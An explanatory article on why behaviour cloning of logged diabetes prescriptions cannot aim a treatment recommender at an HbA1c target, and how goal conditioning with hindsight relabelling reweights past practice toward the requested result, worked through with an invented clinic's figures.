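# Why imitating logged prescriptions cannot aim a treatment recommender at a clinical target, and what goal conditioning changes

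## Prescription records, treatment policies and clinical targets

A treatment recommender is a program that suggests prescriptions based on a patient's record. Developers often build one from hospital records of past patients' test results, the drugs their doctors chose, and the results of later tests. The simplest way to learn from these records is to train a model to predict the doctor's choice. That model learns existing practice, and its user cannot ask it for a particular result, such as a blood-sugar level below some threshold. Goal conditioning makes the desired result an input to the model. Whether the suggested drugs would then produce that result depends heavily on what the records contain.

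AI systems already prescribe in a few narrow settings. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes a programme, announced in January, in which an AI system takes part in renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had also approved a system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, under physician review.

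### Type 2 diabetes and HbA1c

Type 2 diabetes is a convenient case for studying recommenders because doctors base much of its treatment on one measurement, blood sugar. Patients' bodies respond poorly to insulin, so their blood sugar stays high, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Doctors usually begin with advice on diet and a first drug, add other drugs if blood sugar stays high, and move some patients on to insulin.

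The number is HbA1c, a blood test result that gives the percentage of haemoglobin in red blood cells with sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over about three months. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), an HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an average of about 154 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, and each further percentage point adds roughly 29. The conversion is imprecise for any one person, since the 95% range around that average runs from 123 to 185. HbA1c also does not measure swings in blood sugar or hypoglycaemia, the episodes of low blood sugar that some diabetes drugs can cause.

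For many adults who are not pregnant, the same document gives a goal of below 7%. NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2015, last revised February 2026), the guideline for England, varies the target with the patient's treatment and circumstances. It recommends 6.5% for people who manage with diet alone or with a first treatment that does not cause hypoglycaemia, and 7.0% for people on a drug that can. If HbA1c rises to 7.5% or more on the first treatment, doctors should intensify the medicines and aim for 7.0%. They may relax the target for someone who is frail, who has a short life expectancy, or for whom a hypoglycaemic episode would be dangerous, for instance because the person drives for a living.

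### What the log holds

The log, or logged data, is the stored record of patients' measurements, the prescriptions they received and what was measured afterwards. In *Clinical Decision Transformer*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a diabetes recommender from a log of 4,788 patients whom a Korean hospital admitted between January 2015 and July 2021, with an average of 13.6 admissions each. Every admission has 14 background entries (age, sex, and diagnoses such as heart failure), space for 18 laboratory tests, and a yes or no for each of 12 classes of medicine. Nine of those classes lower blood sugar, and the other three treat blood pressure, blood fats and nerve damage. The log does not include doses, so a patient on one small injection of insulin a day has the same entry as a patient on four large ones.

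Logs of this kind have many missing values. In the Korean data, LDL cholesterol is missing from 99.6% of admissions and HbA1c from 37.3%, but blood glucose from only 2.7%. These values are not missing at random, because someone decided each time whether to order the test. As Lee and colleagues point out, a clinician may skip a test because the patient's condition is already clear or because something else is more pressing, and earlier research found that the rate of missing tests can be associated with mortality and diagnosis.

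Guidelines create a similar pattern. The American Diabetes Association advises testing HbA1c about every three months for people who are not meeting their goal or have recently changed treatment, and allows testing twice a year for people who are stable. A long gap between two results may therefore mean that the patient was doing well, but it may also mean that the patient stopped coming to appointments.

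*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats chronic illness as a continuous process that clinicians observe only at scattered times, roughly once a quarter for HbA1c. Because the test covers the previous two to three months, a sample taken three weeks after a drug change still partly reflects the old drug.

### What the log lacks

Suppose a patient started insulin in March and had an HbA1c of 6.8% in June. No medical record can show what the June figure would have been on tablets, because the patient received only one of the two treatments. Statisticians call that missing figure a counterfactual outcome. Lee and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their recommender. Wherever it suggested different drugs from the doctor's, there was no real HbA1c to check the suggestion against, so they had to train a second model to estimate one.

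The log often lacks the doctor's reason as well, though in principle it could be recorded. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023), in the systematic review *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, note that prescribers do not routinely record the indication (the condition the drug is meant to treat), despite recommendations that they should. Even a recorded indication would explain only part of the decision. For example, "type 2 diabetes" explains why a patient is on a glucose-lowering drug, but not why the doctor chose that particular one.

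NICE tells doctors making that choice to weigh each drug's effect on HbA1c and weight, how well it protects the heart and kidneys, its contraindications (such as heart failure for pioglitazone and very poor kidney function for metformin), its cost, and the patient's preferences. The Korean log covers some of this, with entries for heart failure and dialysis and a test that bears on kidney function. But its 14 background entries include nothing on body weight, frailty, past hypoglycaemia, occupation or the patient's wishes. Two patients can therefore look identical in such a log even though their doctor had a good reason to treat them differently.

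A prescription is also not the same as a treatment taken. Singh and colleagues separate clinical actions, such as adding a drug, from operational ones, such as confirming an appointment or following up with a patient by phone, which affect whether the clinical action takes place. They argue that most earlier work combines the two, making it impossible to distinguish a poor choice of drug from a good choice that nobody carried out.

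### States, actions, policies and targets

A few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions), let us describe exactly what a recommender does with a log.

The state, written s, is what the record shows about a patient at the moment of prescribing, including history. How much history to include is a judgement. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025), which studies rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, draws on earlier research to suggest that it is enough to include the current measurements, the most recent treatment and its result, and a few simple aggregates of earlier history. Anything missing from the record is also missing from s, so a patient's frailty is included only if somebody recorded it.

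The action, a, is the drug, dose or set of drugs prescribed at one decision. Twelve classes of medicine, each given or withheld, make 4,096 possible sets, of which 441 occur in the data Lee and colleagues used. For each patient, a log lists a state, an action and the outcome measured next, then a new state, a new action, and so on until the record stops.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always add a second drug when HbA1c is above 7.5%" is a policy in which one action has probability 1. The policy that produced the log is the behaviour policy, μ(a|s), which is how often clinicians chose action a in state s. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers have to estimate it from how similar patients were treated. Singh and colleagues describe it as a mixture of clinicians' decisions, their organisations' defaults, and the peculiarities of individual patients.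 It therefore isn't the policy of any one doctor. If patients in some state received one drug 60% of the time, that could mean every doctor varied the choice, or that six doctors in ten always prescribed that drug and the others never did.

The target (or goal), g, is the later clinical state or range that the recommender's user asks for, such as HbA1c below 7%. It must specify a time, such as the next test or any point in the following year. NICE advises doctors to agree an individual HbA1c target with each patient, but the Korean log records the HbA1c that patients reached and not the targets they agreed. A result of 7.8% could therefore mean that a patient missed a target of below 7%, or that a frail patient met a target of 8%.

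### An invented clinic and three questions

Suppose a log includes a group of patients with the same recorded state s, an HbA1c of 8.5% on one drug. Their doctors either keep the current drug (A), add a second drug (B) or start insulin (C). The target g is an HbA1c below 7% at the next test. All the numbers in this example are invented and don't show how well any real drug works.

| Prescription | Share of patients who receive it | Share of those who reach the target | Patients, out of 1,000 | Number who reach the target |
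|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the current drug | 60% | 10% | 600 | 60 |
| B: add a second drug | 30% | 40% | 300 | 120 |
| C: start insulin | 10% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| All patients | 100% | 23% | 1,000 | 230 |

The column of shares is the behaviour policy in this state, with μ(A|s) = 0.6, μ(B|s) = 0.3 and μ(C|s) = 0.1. Multiplying each treatment's share by its success rate and adding the results gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, so the doctors reach the target in 23% of cases.

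The doctors in the imaginary log leave 60% of these patients on a drug that is not controlling their blood sugar, although NICE recommends intensifying treatment at 7.5%. Real doctors also often continue with what a patient already takes. Matsson and colleagues call this common in chronic disease, and the usual reason they give is that the treatment is working, which is hardly the case at 8.5%. But a doctor might want to find out first whether the patient is taking the tablets, might have relaxed the target for someone frail, or might have put the decision off. The imaginary log does not record which of these reasons applied.

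A recommender built on this log could be answering any of three questions, which are easy to confuse because the answer to each is the name of a drug.

One question is what doctors would prescribe, and the answer is the behaviour policy, 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The standard way to learn this policy is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the logged action from the state. The natural test is agreement with clinicians. Nolla Health, for example, reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its acne system's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). However the system arrived at its choices, this figure measures whether clinicians approve of them, not how many patients' skin improved.

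Success rates show which treatments tend to precede a good result. In the invented log, an HbA1c below 7% followed B in 40% of cases and A in 10%. This rate is written P(g|s,a), the probability of the target given the state and the action. Goal conditioning uses this kind of information by making the target an input, so the model can favour prescriptions that came before that target in the past. The rates can be counted directly from the log if enough patients received each treatment and had the later test.

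The table does not show what would cause a good result, which is what a patient would most want to know. For example, it does not show whether 40% of the 600 people who stayed on A would have reached the target if they had received B. The 40% would be a fair estimate if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar records, which is why medicine relies on randomised trials. But doctors choose for reasons, many of them unrecorded. When the reason for a prescription also affects the outcome (confounding), a drug's success rate depends partly on who was given it. HbA1c can even fall for reasons unrelated to the prescription. NICE warns that a low reading may come from failing kidneys or sudden weight loss, and a patient who dropped below 7% that way would still count as one of the 230.

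## What a model trained on past prescriptions learns, and why it cannot be given a target

A model trained by behaviour cloning (a clone, for short) takes a patient's state s and assigns a probability, π(a|s), to each possible prescription a. For each decision in the log, training adjusts the model to make the doctor's prescription more probable. What the model learns depends on the loss, the number that training minimises.

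### The cloning loss and its minimum

For a log of N decisions, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the patient's state at decision i, and aᵢ is what the doctor prescribed. A decision adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave the logged prescription a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The formula has no term for what happened next, so a prescription after which HbA1c fell to 6.5% counts the same as one after which it rose to 10%.

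Imitation learning in general has this property. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, define it as minimising the difference between a teacher's choices and the model's, summed over the states in the teacher's record. Mathematical descriptions of sequential decisions normally include a reward, which scores each result, but in this definition the learner has no access to it. They use "teacher" instead of the usual "expert" because the teacher may not be good at the task.

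To find the policy with the lowest loss, take all the patients in a single state s. In a large log, prescription a makes up a fraction μ(a|s) of their doctors' decisions, so the average loss in that state is −Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|s). For any positive number x, log x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Putting x = π(a|s)/μ(a|s) and summing over the prescriptions that occur in the log gives

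Σₐ μ(a|s) log [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] ≤ Σₐ π(a|s) − 1 ≤ 0

Rearranging this shows that no policy has a lower loss than the behaviour policy's own, −Σₐ μ(a|s) log μ(a|s), and that only π = μ reaches it. A real model at best comes close to μ, because the prescription log is finite and the model has to pool patients who merely look alike, but training always pulls it towards what the doctors did.

In the invented clinic, the doctors keep the current drug (A) for 60% of patients, add a second drug (B) for 30% and start insulin (C) for 10%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.90. A model that gives B a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each has a loss of 1.68. If we assume, to simplify the arithmetic, that each treatment's success rate doesn't depend on who receives it, the second model would bring 38% of patients below 7%, compared with 23% for the first. Training would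 still produce the first, because it minimizes the loss.

The developer must also decide how to turn probabilities into a suggestion, and one way is to draw a prescription at random according to those probabilities. Out of 1,000 patients, about 600 would then get A, 300 would get B and 100 would get C, and the clone would match the doctors' 23%. But a random suggestion is hard to explain to a patient, so a developer may prefer to show only the most likely prescription. All 1,000 patients would then get A, and 10% would reach the target. Although the clone has learned the doctors' behaviour perfectly, it would do less than half as well as they do because it would never suggest B or C, which happened to work better.

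### How developers build and score medication recommenders

G-BERT, which Shang and colleagues published in 2019, was the first medication recommender to use a language model, according to *Enhancing Medication Recommendation with LLM Text Representation* (2024). *Multi-modal Graph Learning over UMLS Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes G-BERT's two training stages. The network first learned to reconstruct the diagnosis and drug codes of a hospital visit, much as a language model learns to fill in hidden words. It then learned to recommend drugs for the current visit from the patient's history and current diagnoses. Lee and colleagues point out that G-BERT uses no laboratory results. Two diabetes patients with the same codes therefore get the same suggestion, even if one has an HbA1c of 6.5% and the other 11%.

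More recent systems have better architectures but the same aim. *ARMR* (Wu, Wu and Jing, 2025) trains a recommender on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of critical-care records. The smaller one supplied 6,350 patients with 15,032 visits. The recommender takes the diagnosis and procedure codes for each visit, plus the drugs from earlier visits, and outputs a probability for each of 131 drug classes. It recommends every class that scores above 0.5. On average, about 30% of the drugs at a visit are new to the patient, so the system has separate components for continuing old drugs and introducing new ones.

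ARMR's loss combines a cross-entropy for each drug class with a penalty whenever a class the doctor prescribed fails to score well above one the doctor did not. Both compare the model's output only with the logged drugs. The cross-entropy alone is lowest when the predicted probability for a class equals the share of similar patients who received it, so a cut-off of 0.5 selects only classes that most similar patients received. In the invented clinic, neither the second drug (30%) nor insulin (10%) would be selected.

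Researchers score these systems by agreement with the doctor's list. Suppose a doctor prescribed four drugs and the model suggested five, of which three match. By the usual formulas, which *GRAIN* (2026) sets out, the scores are:

- Precision is the share of the suggested drugs that the doctor prescribed, here 3/5.
- Recall is the share of the prescribed drugs that the model suggested, here 3/4.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67.
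- Jaccard similarity is the number of matching drugs divided by the number of different drugs on the two lists together, here 3/6.

On MIMIC-III, ARMR has an F1 of 69.6% and a Jaccard similarity of 54.5%, compared with 65.1% and 49.4% for logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. These figures depend heavily on how finely researchers divide the drugs. RETAIN, an older recommender, has an F1 of 64.7% on MIMIC-III in Wu and colleagues' comparison, which uses drug classes, but only 25.1% in *RePrompT* (2026), which uses specific drugs.

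An average score can also hide which drugs a model gets right. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) divides drugs into four groups by how often they occur. On MIMIC-III, logistic regression has an F1 of 68.6% for the most frequent group and 3.5% for the rarest, while RETAIN has 69.7% and 1.9%. These models almost never correctly suggest a drug that doctors seldom use, whether the doctors' reasons are good or bad.

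Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Population Priors as Structured Retrieval for EHR Medication Set Prediction*, built a system whose imitation of past prescribing is easy to see because it starts from a table of counts. For each diagnosis, the table gives the share of past admissions in which the patient received each class of drug. For a new patient, the program averages these shares over the patient's diagnoses, divides by how common each class is overall, and passes the top 30 candidates to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to make the final choice. On 1,004 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the table alone had an F1 of 0.248, the language model alone 0.223, and the full system 0.338. The researchers say that their study is about predicting medication classes and is not prescribing advice, and they warn that the table reflects historical prescribing, which may vary between institutions,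 periods and patient groups.

In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) doubt that the doctor's list is the right standard for scoring a model. They note that metoprolol and carvedilol are both acceptable for heart failure, so a model that names one when the doctor chose the other would lose marks for a reasonable answer. They also object to merging all the prescriptions of a hospital stay into one list. In MIMIC-IV, the sets of drugs that doctors prescribe at different moments of the same stay have an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.054.

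Their own test has 1,547 multiple-choice questions, each about one moment of prescribing. The options are the drugs, doses and routes that the doctor ordered, plus five wrong answers tailored to the patient. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong answers and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate. Across 16 language models, F1 ranged from 45.2% to 77.1%, and the best model chose exactly the right set for 46.1% of the questions. The format avoids penalizing reasonable alternatives by leaving them out of the options. However, the correct answer is still whatever the doctor ordered, so the score does not depend on how the patient fared.

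### Delayed intensification

A recommender with an F1 of 100% would suggest the doctor's exact list for every patient, including any drug the doctor continued after it had stopped working. Diabetes researchers have measured how often doctors do this and call it therapeutic or clinical inertia. *Complementary Yet Distinct Roles of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and SGLT2 Inhibitors* traces the idea to a 2001 definition of it as the failure to start or intensify treatment when the patient's condition calls for it.

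In British records, only 29.1% of patients with an uncontrolled HbA1c (11,330 of roughly 39,000) had their treatment intensified within the following 12 months, according to *Therapeutic Inertia Among Individuals With Uncontrolled Type 2 Diabetes* (2024). A model trained to imitate these records would, on average, assign a probability of about 29% to intensification within the year. If it always recommended the more likely option, it would recommend no change, except for identifiable groups in which most patients had their treatment intensified.

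Other studies measure the delay in intensifying treatment. *Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a systematic review, includes a study in which the median time to intensification was 17.1 months for patients with an HbA1c between 8.0% and 9.9%, and 10.1 months for those above 10%. In the cohort behind *Delay in treatment intensification increases the risks of cardiovascular events*, only 64% of patients whose HbA1c stayed at 7% or higher for two years after diagnosis received intensified treatment in that time.

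German, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Low uptake and disparities in therapeutic inertia of cardiorenal protective diabetes medications*, tried to rule out the possibility that some of these patients could not safely take another drug. They studied 10,345 patients who had an HbA1c above target, a clinical reason to take an SGLT2 inhibitor or a GLP-1 receptor agonist, and no contraindication. Both are newer classes of diabetes drug that also protect the heart and kidneys. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate of new prescriptions ranged from 0.9% to 4.3% for SGLT2 inhibitors and from 1.2% to 5.2% for GLP-1 receptor agonists. After adjustment for social, clinical and service factors, Black patients were 41% less likely than White patients to receive a new SGLT2 inhibitor and 38% less likely to receive a new GLP-1 receptor agonist. A clone would learn this gap from any input that reveals race, directly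 or indirectly, and its agreement score would rise as a result.

Prescribing also changes over time. Medicine Matters, a medical news site, reported on a study of people starting metformin, the usual first drug. Of those who started in 2005, 47% received a second-line treatment within five years, compared with 36% of those who started in 2013. A clone's advice therefore depends on which years of records its developer used.

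Not every delay is a mistake, however. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* reports that the patients who took their medicines most reliably had about 1.5 times the odds of intensification after a high HbA1c, compared with the least reliable group. Doctors may hold back because they suspect that the patient is not taking the drugs already prescribed, which a prescription log would not show. In the much smaller study *Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management*, 58.5% of diabetes patients whose doctors showed inertia were still uncontrolled after 90 days, compared with 61.4% of the others. The two groups had only 65 and 127 patients, so waiting could still have had a sizeable benefit or harm. Ninety days is also a short time for HbA1c to reflect a new drug, and doctors may have acted sooner on the harder cases.

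Singh and colleagues take a firmer view of patients who have "stalled", meaning that their blood sugar has failed to improve for much longer than the treatment should need, for example 16 weeks while a doctor is adjusting the dose of metformin. They argue that carrying on as before is then by definition the wrong policy. The prescription may not be at fault, since a patient who has stopped taking the tablets may need a phone call more than a new drug, and a model that only predicts prescriptions cannot suggest a call.

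### Why a clone has no place for a target

The cloning loss rewards a model only for agreeing with the logged prescription, and the policy that agrees best is the behaviour policy, μ(a|s). That policy depends on the patient's state and on nothing else. A user who wants an HbA1c below 7% and a user who would accept 8% enter the same state, so they get the same answer:

π(a|s, target below 7%) = π(a|s, target below 8%) = μ(a|s)

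Lee and colleagues argue that G-BERT's structure prevents it from steering treatment in an intended direction, because it clones the prescriptions in the records.

Adding an input for the target after training would not help, because the model would have learned no response to it. Including the input during training but filling it with random targets would not help either. A clone learns to use an input only if it helps predict the prescription, and a random target carries no information about what the doctor prescribed. The policy with the lowest loss would therefore ignore the target and still be μ(a|s).

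Some recommenders also penalise combinations of drugs that interact dangerously. The penalty pushes them away from these combinations, so they no longer learn μ(a|s) exactly. But the penalty works the same way for every user, and users still cannot specify a particular HbA1c as a target.

### The case for imitation

A clone can still give good advice, even though its structure leaves no way to set a target. If nine doctors in ten treat a certain kind of patient well and the tenth makes a mistake, a model that always suggests the most common treatment will avoid the mistake. Matsson and colleagues propose using clones this way. They fit decision trees, which sort patients into groups through a series of simple questions, and recommend the treatment doctors chose most often in each group. A clinician can read the tree and see the reason for each recommendation.

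They tested the idea on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody had treated patients according to the new policies, so they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment matched it. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients the estimate is based on.

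| Policy | Arthritis: estimated value | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: estimated value | Sepsis: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the doctors did | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Commonest treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Best average outcome among the three commonest | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The arthritis value is 10 minus a score of disease activity at the next visit, so the most common treatment scores 1.8 points better than the doctors' own practice. The sepsis value counts +100 for each survivor and −100 for each death, so 71.6 corresponds to about 86% survival and 74.1 to about 87%.

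The arthritis result is fairly solid, because the ranges for the two policies stayed well apart when the researchers repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the data. The sepsis result is not, because the range for the most common treatment runs from 66.8 to 82.9. In the bottom row of the table, random treatment appears to save nearly every sepsis patient, but that estimate rests on an effective sample of fewer than two patients. Four reinforcement learning policies had a similar problem in arthritis, with effective samples between 3 and 7. Staying close to what doctors do made it possible to check whether the policy was any better.

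A majority vote removes mistakes that only a few doctors make but keeps those that most of them share, which may well include delayed intensification. In the invented clinic, the majority choice is to keep the current drug, and following it lowers the success rate from 23% to 10%. Matsson and colleagues use one tree to predict whether treatment changes and another to predict the new treatment, so a developer could raise the probability of a change for everyone. This would counteract a general habit of waiting, but it would not let a user choose a target HbA1c. When a clone's suggestions decide a whole course of treatment, small errors can also build up in unfamiliar states.

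Clones are also useful as parts of other systems. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) estimated how clinicians would treat each patient from the most similar patients in the record. They used the estimates to keep their reinforcement learning program away from treatments that clinicians rarely chose, and to weight past patients when evaluating the result. Both tasks require an accurate copy of clinical practice, including its faults.

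### Possible ways to give a clone a target

Doctors do have targets, and a hospital could record them. Suppose the invented clinic's doctors were aiming for an HbA1c below 7% in half of their patients and had relaxed the target for the rest. The log might then look like this:

| Doctor's target | A: keep the current drug | B: add a second drug | C: start insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
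| Relaxed | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Both groups together | 60% | 30% | 10% |

A clone trained without the doctor's target learns the bottom row, which mixes prescriptions written with two different intentions. If the target is part of the state, the clone learns the other two rows, and a user can switch between them. This is an exception to the argument, and it might arise by accident if the model's input includes clinical notes that mention targets. But the model would still imitate what doctors prescribe when they aim for a result, whether or not they achieve it. If the success rates of the three treatments are the same in both groups, doctors who aim for an HbA1c below 7% achieve it in only 29.5% of cases.

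A user could instead enter a false HbA1c. Doctors intensify treatment sooner when HbA1c is higher, as the delays of 17.1 and 10.1 months suggest, so a clone given 10.5% in place of 8.5% may well recommend stronger treatment. But that prescription would be for a sicker patient, and the stronger drugs could push this patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The user also can't tell from the model which false value corresponds to a target of 7% and which to 8%. The false value may also conflict with the patient's other results, such as blood glucose, and produce a combination that is rare or absent in the training data.

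Ranking the clone's suggestions by their results is a better method. In the invented clinic, a developer could take the two most common prescriptions, A and B, look up how often each preceded an HbA1c below 7%, and recommend B because its success rate was higher. A different target could change the ranking, so a user can aim this system. However, the clone only supplies the shortlist. The ranking depends on success rates, which the developer had to estimate separately, using the recorded outcomes. Training only on cases that reached the target also uses outcomes, but to select the data.

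Matsson and colleagues tried a version of this ranking, which chooses from the most common treatments the one with the best average outcome, and distinguish it from classical behaviour cloning. Its estimated value in arthritis was 3.2, the highest in the table, but the effective sample size was only 17. They warn that unrecorded confounding could make this estimate too high.

A user can tell a language model to suggest drugs that will bring HbA1c below 7%. The answer may well change with the number, because general language models are trained on guidelines and textbooks that connect targets with treatments. But if a developer then trains the model to reproduce logged prescriptions, and the training examples do not mention targets, that training teaches it nothing about which drugs bring patients below 7%. Adding the same sentence about the target to every example would not help, because a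 sentence that never varies cannot help predict which drug the doctor chose.

In the system that Agarwal and colleagues built, a user could add a target to the language model's instructions, but the candidates would still come from a table that records how often doctors prescribed each class of drug but not the results. Language models can also overlook information they are given. Chen and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes did this with information stated in the patient's record. A requested HbA1c can guide the choice of drug based on the log only if the training examples pair each prescription with the HbA1c that followed it.

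## How goal conditioning works and how much it can improve on past practice

An ordinary log records each prescription and the results that followed it. Hindsight relabelling takes a past treatment course from the log and treats the result the patient reached as if it had been the target, so it works even if no doctor ever wrote a target down.

### From a logged course to training examples

Suppose a patient in the invented clinic has an HbA1c of 8.5% on one drug in March. The doctor adds a second drug, and the June result is 6.8%. The doctor then leaves both drugs unchanged, and by September HbA1c has risen to 7.4%. Relabelling turns this course into three training examples:

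| State | Result used as the target | Prescription to predict |
|---|---|---|
| March: 8.5% on one drug | 6.8% after three months | Add a second drug |
| March: 8.5% on one drug | 7.4% after six months | Add a second drug |
| June: 6.8% on two drugs | 7.4% after three months | Keep both drugs |

The March prescription appears twice because any later result can serve as its label. Training then works like behaviour cloning with one more input, the target gᵢ:

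L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ,gᵢ)

The model still predicts what the doctor prescribed, but the result each patient reached now helps it predict, since patients who reached 6.8% will tend to have received different drugs from patients who stayed at 8.5%. After training, the user enters a new patient's state, with the desired result in place of the reached one.

Users usually want a range, such as below 7%, rather than an exact figure. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, point out that a reached state is evidence about every set of states that contains it. The June result of 6.8% is therefore an example of "below 7%", "below 8%" and "between 6.5% and 7%", and a developer should list the course under all of these ranges. Picking one range at random would underrepresent results that fall into many ranges. A result of 6.8% falls into more ranges than one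 of 7.4%, so it would appear too rarely under "below 8%".

Success also depends on which measurements the target includes. In robot simulations, many systems use the whole later state as the target, so a robot that should only move a cube must also reproduce the final position of its own arm. When Vélez García and colleagues limited the target to the relevant measurements, average success on object-handling tasks rose from 24.5% to 55.0%. In a maze task where the whole state was already the right target, success hardly changed (47.2% and 47.5%). The equivalent mistake in diabetes would be to ask for a future patient record that matches on all 18 laboratory tests when the user cares about only one.

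### What the trained model computes

The cloning loss has its minimum at the share of similar patients who received each prescription. The same argument applies here, except that "similar patients" now means those with the same state and the same later result. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore leads to P(a|s,g), the probability that a patient in state s who later reached g had received a. Bayes' rule splits this probability into familiar parts:

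π(a|s,g) = μ(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

The model reweights each prescription in past practice by how often the target followed it, divided by how often the target followed overall. A drug with an average success rate keeps its old share of prescriptions, and one with twice the average rate doubles its share.

In the invented clinic, the 230 patients who reached an HbA1c below 7% were 60 on A, 120 on B and 50 on C.

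| Prescription | Doctors' share, μ(a\|s) | Success rate, P(g\|s,a) | Success rate divided by the average | New share, π(a\|s,g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the current drug | 60% | 10% | 0.43 | 26% |
| B: add a second drug | 30% | 40% | 1.74 | 52% |
| C: start insulin | 10% | 50% | 2.17 | 22% |

If each drug's success rate stayed the same for the patients who newly receive it, prescribing in the new proportions would bring 0.26 × 0.1 + 0.52 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 34% of patients below 7%, up from 23%. Always choosing C would bring 50% below 7%. A program that shows only the most likely prescription would always suggest B, which would bring 40% below 7%.

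Unlike a clone, the model changes its proportions when the target changes. Suppose that HbA1c is below 8% after A in 40% of cases, after B in 60% and after C in 70% (again invented numbers). Requesting "below 8%" gives A 49%, B 37% and C 14%. The model now suggests A, the current drug, most often because many patients reach the easier target without a change. Success rises only from 49% to 52% because the three drugs' success rates differ less for this target.

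The new shares depend only on the patients who reached the target. A gets 26% because it accounts for 60 of the 230 successes, and it would still get 26% if those 60 had come from 100 patients instead of 600. The model alone therefore can't distinguish a popular drug that seldom works from a rarely prescribed drug that usually does. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case. If doctors give 1% of patients a drug that works 99% of the time, and everyone else a drug that works 1% of the time, each drug accounts for half of the successes. The model then prescribes the nearly useless drug half the time, however large the log.

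*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to plain relabelling. It distinguishes the learner's original goal, the outcome it achieved, and the goal that relabelling assigns afterwards. If a doctor aims for 7% and the patient ends at 7.8%, relabelling produces a good example of how to reach 7.8% but discards the fact that the treatment missed 7%. The paper adds a second term to the loss that makes actions less probable if they ended far from the original goal. This term requires a record of that goal, which the Korean diabetes log, for example, lacks.

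A developer can recover the information about failures by also training an ordinary clone on all 1,000 patients. Dividing each drug's goal-conditioned share by its share in the clone gives the fourth column of the table, which ranks the drugs by success rate, with C first.

### Four kinds of target

Researchers use the same procedure with several kinds of label, and the names can be confusing.

| Method | What the model receives as its target | Example |
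|---|---|---|
| State goals | A later measurement or range | HbA1c of 6.8% in three months |
| Return conditioning | A total score for the whole course | Six of the next eight quarterly tests below 7% |
| Success conditioning | A yes-or-no event | Below 7% at the next test: yes |
| Cloning successful cases | Nothing, because the developer removes the other cases before training | Only the 230 patients who got below 7% |

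With return conditioning, the user has to update the requested score during treatment. If the original request was for six good tests out of eight and the first two were good, the request should now be for four out of the remaining six. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the learned policy again equals past practice, reweighted by how often the requested score followed each treatment choice.

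Cloning only successful cases gives the same 26%, 52% and 22% as success conditioning on "below 7%". But the resulting model has no input for a target, so a user who wants "below 8%" needs a second model. It also isn't trained on the other 770 patients, whereas a goal-conditioned model trains on everyone and may learn something from those patients that carries over, such as which drugs doctors avoid when the kidneys are failing.

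Relabelling goes back to Kaelbling in 1993, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026). Its most common form is Hindsight Experience Replay (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), which used relabelled attempts inside ordinary reinforcement learning so that a robot that missed its target could still learn from the place it reached. The method assumed that each goal is either reached or missed and that each state achieves exactly one goal. Ranges such as "below 7%" and "below 8%" violate the second assumption because one result can meet both.

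Later methods dropped the reinforcement learning and kept only the prediction of actions. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, treat three of them as versions of one algorithm:

- Upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) takes a desired return or goal as input and outputs an action, where conventional methods would predict the return.
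- Goal-conditioned supervised learning (2021) does this for later states at a fixed time ahead.
- Decision Transformer (2021) applies it to a fixed log, using the network design behind language models to read the whole history. Lee and colleagues later adapted it to diabetes.

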